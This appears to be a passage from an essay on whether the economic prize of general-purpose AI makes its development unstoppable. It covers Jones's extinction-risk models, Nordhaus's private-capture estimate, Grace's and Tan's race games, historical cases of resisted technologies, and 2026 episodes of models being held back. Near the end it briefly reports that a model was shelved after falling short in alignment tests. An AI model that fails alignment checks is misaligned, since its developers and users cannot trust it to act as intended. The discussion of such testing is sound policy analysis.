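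How soon they reach that point depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

With γ at 1, people should keep using the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as at the start and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk for a 57 percent rise in consumption. With γ at 3, they should accept a risk of only about 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, that risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption from the beginning, and people should not use the AI at all.

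Jones admits that the yearly risks are "completely made up". In a second model, he avoids choosing one by asking how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking. In this model, consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10 percent | AI brings infinite consumption | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
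| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. By Jones's numbers, an average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that limit when γ is 2, and ordinary growth would close some of the remaining gap anyway.

In the same model, Russell's prize, treated as an immediate tenfold rise in consumption followed by ordinary 2 percent growth, would justify a one-time risk of about 25 percent with γ at 1, 6.5 percent with γ at 2 and 2.5 percent with γ at 3. The prize is also smaller if extra dollars count for less as people get richer. Valued at what a dollar is worth to someone on the world's average income today, $13.5 quadrillion becomes about $3.5 quadrillion with γ at 1 and $1.4 quadrillion with γ at 2.

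These calculations use averages, but Jones points out that people in the poorest countries would accept larger gambles, because extra consumption would do much more for them. Their incomes would also rise most in Russell's scenario. But extinction would kill everyone, so rich and poor cannot each choose their own level of risk.

Better health changes the results most. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, the acceptable risk would rise to more than a quarter even with γ at 3. Unlike extra consumption, longer lives do not lose their value as people get richer. This makes Russell's later argument that many benefits do not require AGI more important. If narrower systems can deliver most of the medical gains, those gains cannot justify the additional risk of building AGI.

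Jones finds a γ of 1 or less unappealing because it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those estimates exceed the risk that faster growth alone would justify with γ at 2 or 3, but they are well below the risk that would be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate.

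People can also pay to reduce the risk. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones allows for the chance that the money would achieve little, and finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if he gives no weight to future generations. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

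## Does a large prize make development unstoppable?

Russell's $13.5 quadrillion is the total gain to everyone on Earth, but a few companies and governments decide whether to build general-purpose AI. A prize of that size makes development unstoppable only if these builders expect a large enough share of it, still want it even when the technology could kill them, and can overcome anyone who tries to stop them.

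### What the builders would keep

Companies rarely keep most of the value of what they invent. If a firm finds a way to make batteries at half the cost, it can charge nearly the old price at first, but rivals soon copy the method and the price falls. The gain then goes mainly to people who buy batteries. Private capture is the share of the total value that the innovator keeps as profit.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus used data on American business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the gains from their innovations. They captured roughly 7 percent at first, and their profits then eroded by about a fifth each year.

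At 2.2 percent, Russell's $13.5 quadrillion becomes about $300 trillion. Each line of this table adds a less favorable assumption to the lines above it:

| Assumption | Value to all builders together |
|---|---|
| Builders keep 2.2 percent | $300 trillion |
| The gain phases in over twenty years | $150 trillion |
| The chance of success is 10 percent | $15 trillion |
| Investors use a discount rate of 10 percent instead of 5 | $5 trillion |

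By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI, but it is still below every figure in the table. The margin is thin in the table's last line, where a 5 percent chance of success would eliminate it. If the builders' share is worth $150 trillion, a 2 percent chance of success is enough to justify spending $3 trillion.

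Nordhaus's average may not fit AI. A company that got far ahead and kept its rivals out could capture much more than 2.2 percent, while several companies selling nearly identical systems might capture less. But the builders cannot keep most of Russell's prize, because his figure assumes that everyone shares it. Governments have a broader incentive than companies because they can tax the whole gain and also care about military power, which the $13.5 quadrillion leaves out.

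### Investing without the prize

None of this shows that investors are responding to such a calculation. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves attributes the investment to "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilization too far in the future to check now. Investors fear missing a chance that seems brief, and their money makes the promise more believable to others. Vague promises are also easier to maintain after a disappointment than precise ones, because a company that promises AGI can redefine the goal or move the date, while one that promises insulin either delivers it or fails.

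Belsunces Gonçalves interprets public statements and documents, which cannot show how much of the money is due to hype. The paper also treats AGI as not technically feasible, a premise that is much harder to defend after the progress of 2026. But a technology that works can still be hyped, as railways were in Britain in the 1840s, when many investors lost fortunes. Russell's figure has some features of deep hype, since it is enormous and cannot be checked in advance, although he uses it in a book of warnings about AI.

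In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) gives a more ordinary explanation for the race, which is that a few huge technology companies want to automate human labor and much of today's economic activity. Labor income is roughly half of world output, or about $38 trillion in the year Russell used. If AI did a tenth of that work at half the price, its sellers would take in about $1.9 trillion a year. That revenue could justify trillions of dollars of investment without a tenfold rise in GDP.

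These explanations have different consequences for a ban. Investment that depends on hype could collapse when investors lose confidence, as Russell expects. Investment in replacing labor is more durable, but a rule against general-purpose AI might leave much of that business legal, since companies could still sell narrower systems that do particular jobs. Aguirre calls the present course an "implicit choice" and wants people to prevent AGI and superintelligence while they still can.

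### Racing toward a shared disaster

A builder has to survive to benefit from the prize. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that "there's no real incentive to race if the prize is mutual death". Grace illustrates the point with a two-player game, in which the players could be two countries.

Each player starts with ten units of wealth and can spend one unit to build AI. If anyone builds, there may be a disaster that destroys everything both players own. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes the other's ten units. The average result for one player depends on the risk:

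| What the players do | No risk of disaster | 50 percent risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no risk of disaster, this is a classic arms race. Each player does better by building whatever the rival does, even though both would be better off if neither built. With these payoffs, the arms race lasts until the risk reaches 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. Above 90 percent, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

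Grace made up the payoffs, which treat a disaster as a loss only ten times the cost of building AI. Extinction would be far worse. If the loss is 100 units instead of ten, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once the risk exceeds about 8 percent. But a player whose rival is building should still build at any risk up to 90 percent, however large the loss, because the disaster would hit both players either way.

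This is the central result of a paper by the finance researcher David Tan. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Tan compares the player who deploys AGI first, the leader, with the follower:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AGI and π is the chance that it is safe. D is each player's loss from a disaster, I is the cost of deployment, and S is the follower's share of the value. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it does not affect a player's choice between leading and following.

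Suppose the AGI is worth 100 to the leader if there is no disaster and nothing to the follower, deployment costs 1, and there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each player loses 2,000. The leader expects to lose 111 and the follower 200. Going first is better by 89, so both players rush to deploy an AGI that each expects to bring them a large loss. Going first is still better by 89 if each player would lose 20,000 in the disaster instead.

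Tan calls the range of values for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from about 1.1, where going first becomes better than following, to 223, where deployment becomes worthwhile. A worse disaster raises only the upper limit, so the region gets larger. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike can preserve the peace, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more cautious.

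The model is weak because this comparison leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. In the example, both players would then get zero, which is better than losing 111 or 200. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. He acknowledges a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which models the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan and Grace therefore disagree mainly about whether the rival can still be persuaded to stop.

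If the rival can't be stopped, the size of the prize hardly matters. In the example, a prize of 2 is enough to start the race. Russell's $13.5 quadrillion estimate is more relevant when the rival has stopped, because a larger prize makes it more tempting to build alone.

Tan would change the payoffs by making companies put up a deposit that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate, or by guaranteeing the loser of the race a share of the prize. Fully correcting the incentives in the example would take a deposit of 4,000, forty times the value of the AGI, or a 49.9 percent share for the loser. Tan admits that a deposit that large would be impossible in practice, but a smaller one would still make deploying without a certificate less attractive. Inspections could calm the race while both sides are far from AGI. Close to the end, however, the slower side might learn from them that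 it is about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system.

In this version of the model, developers who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to race, because they fear the disaster a rival could cause. If the rival's system would carry a 20 percent risk of disaster instead of 10, the advantage of going first rises from 89 to 289. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

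Grace replies that a worried developer could work on safety instead, since the rival might use the results. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but half of that player's safety work benefits the rival. She assumes that unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and that the rival is somewhat more likely to misuse AGI even if it works. In her model, the player still does better by putting everything into safety, because a safer winner is worth more than a 50 percent chance of winning with an unsafe system. However, the rival might ignore the research, and Grace says that her models probably aren't very good.

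Grace's more lasting point is that a race can be a mistake. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing it doesn't prove that it is wise. AI developers may still continue, because they respond to the risk they believe in, and many may believe it is low.

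### Valuable technologies that people held back

Past cases are a more direct test of whether people can resist a large prize. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples of people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. General-purpose AI could also kill its builders, so they should have an extra reason for restraint.

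One case is geoengineering by releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006, a taboo among scientists limited publication to one or two papers a year. The editor of a climate journal then broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than fifty papers a year. But as of March 2023, opponents had prevented both outdoor experiments that researchers had attempted since 2010. Governments would not use the method without such experiments, so preventing them also kept the method from being used.

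The other case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. According to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, forgoing them for COVID-19 vaccines cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and one million deaths. Ethics boards had little reason to approve the trials, because people would have blamed them if a volunteer died but given them little credit if a vaccine arrived a month early.

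Both cases show that people can resist a technology worth trillions of dollars to society, but they are weaker evidence about technologies worth trillions to their makers. A large country would have gained only about $10 billion a year, net, from geoengineering, and it is unclear whether vaccine makers would have earned much more by being a month earlier. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this uncertainty as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies can charge for what they make, so they probably have more to gain.

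The sums are also much smaller than Russell's. His extra $674 trillion a year is at least 67 times the benefit of geoengineering. The comparison fails in other ways too:

- The taboo on geoengineering began when the field was tiny, whereas many people have already built careers in AI.
- A nuclear plant is easy to recognize during construction, but a data center that is training a dangerous model can look like one that is updating a search engine.
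- Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so preventing most of them prevents most of the harm. One sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

The history of nuclear power suggests that restraint can reinforce itself. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Utilities then built fewer, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper. Limits on releasing AI might similarly slow its development, but companies may be able to make dangerous systems without releasing much.

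Sometimes a valuable technology advances slowly even when nobody opposes it. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming observed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop a drug from the mold until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Russell writes in a note to *Human Compatible* that people had discovered penicillin several times and published its curative powers without anyone seeming to notice. He uses the story to show how badly humans connect information, but it is also a good reason to doubt that a large prize always attracts a strong effort to win it. AI differs from penicillin in that investors have noticed its potential value.

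### Restraint and momentum in 2026

In 2026, governments and companies briefly held back several advanced models. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the government's official framework is voluntary.

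In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up this release for safety reasons while its competitors carried on. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (2026).

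In February, however, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A company that pauses alone risks losing its place to rivals, the problem both Grace's and Tan's games describe. An agreement would reduce that risk. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

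Such agreements carry a legal risk in the United States. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to illegal collusion. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A government limit would avoid much of this risk because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

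By Wolfers's reckoning, Americans could afford to lose the money already spent on AI, so it is a weaker obstacle to a slowdown than it may seem. Companies will find it harder to get out of their commitments to future spending, but their data centers would not necessarily become useless, because they can also run existing models.

How strongly the builders resist should depend on what they are asked to give up. At a 5 percent discount rate, a one-year delay would reduce their $15 trillion share by about $750 billion, while a permanent halt would cost them all of it. If every company waits, none falls behind the others. A conditional limit falls between a short delay and a permanent halt, depending on how soon the companies can meet the condition. Grace criticizes the habit of assuming that a delay is worthless unless it is permanent. A delay of several years could leave time for safety research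 even if someone eventually builds the technology.

The events of 2026 suggest that governments and companies can delay particular models and attach conditions to their release. But AI development continued throughout, so these events are weak evidence that a permanent halt is possible. A permanent halt would also become harder to enforce over time. AI Impacts points out that computer prices are falling faster than the price of the aircraft needed for geoengineering, so the number of groups able to build AGI could keep growing during the halt.
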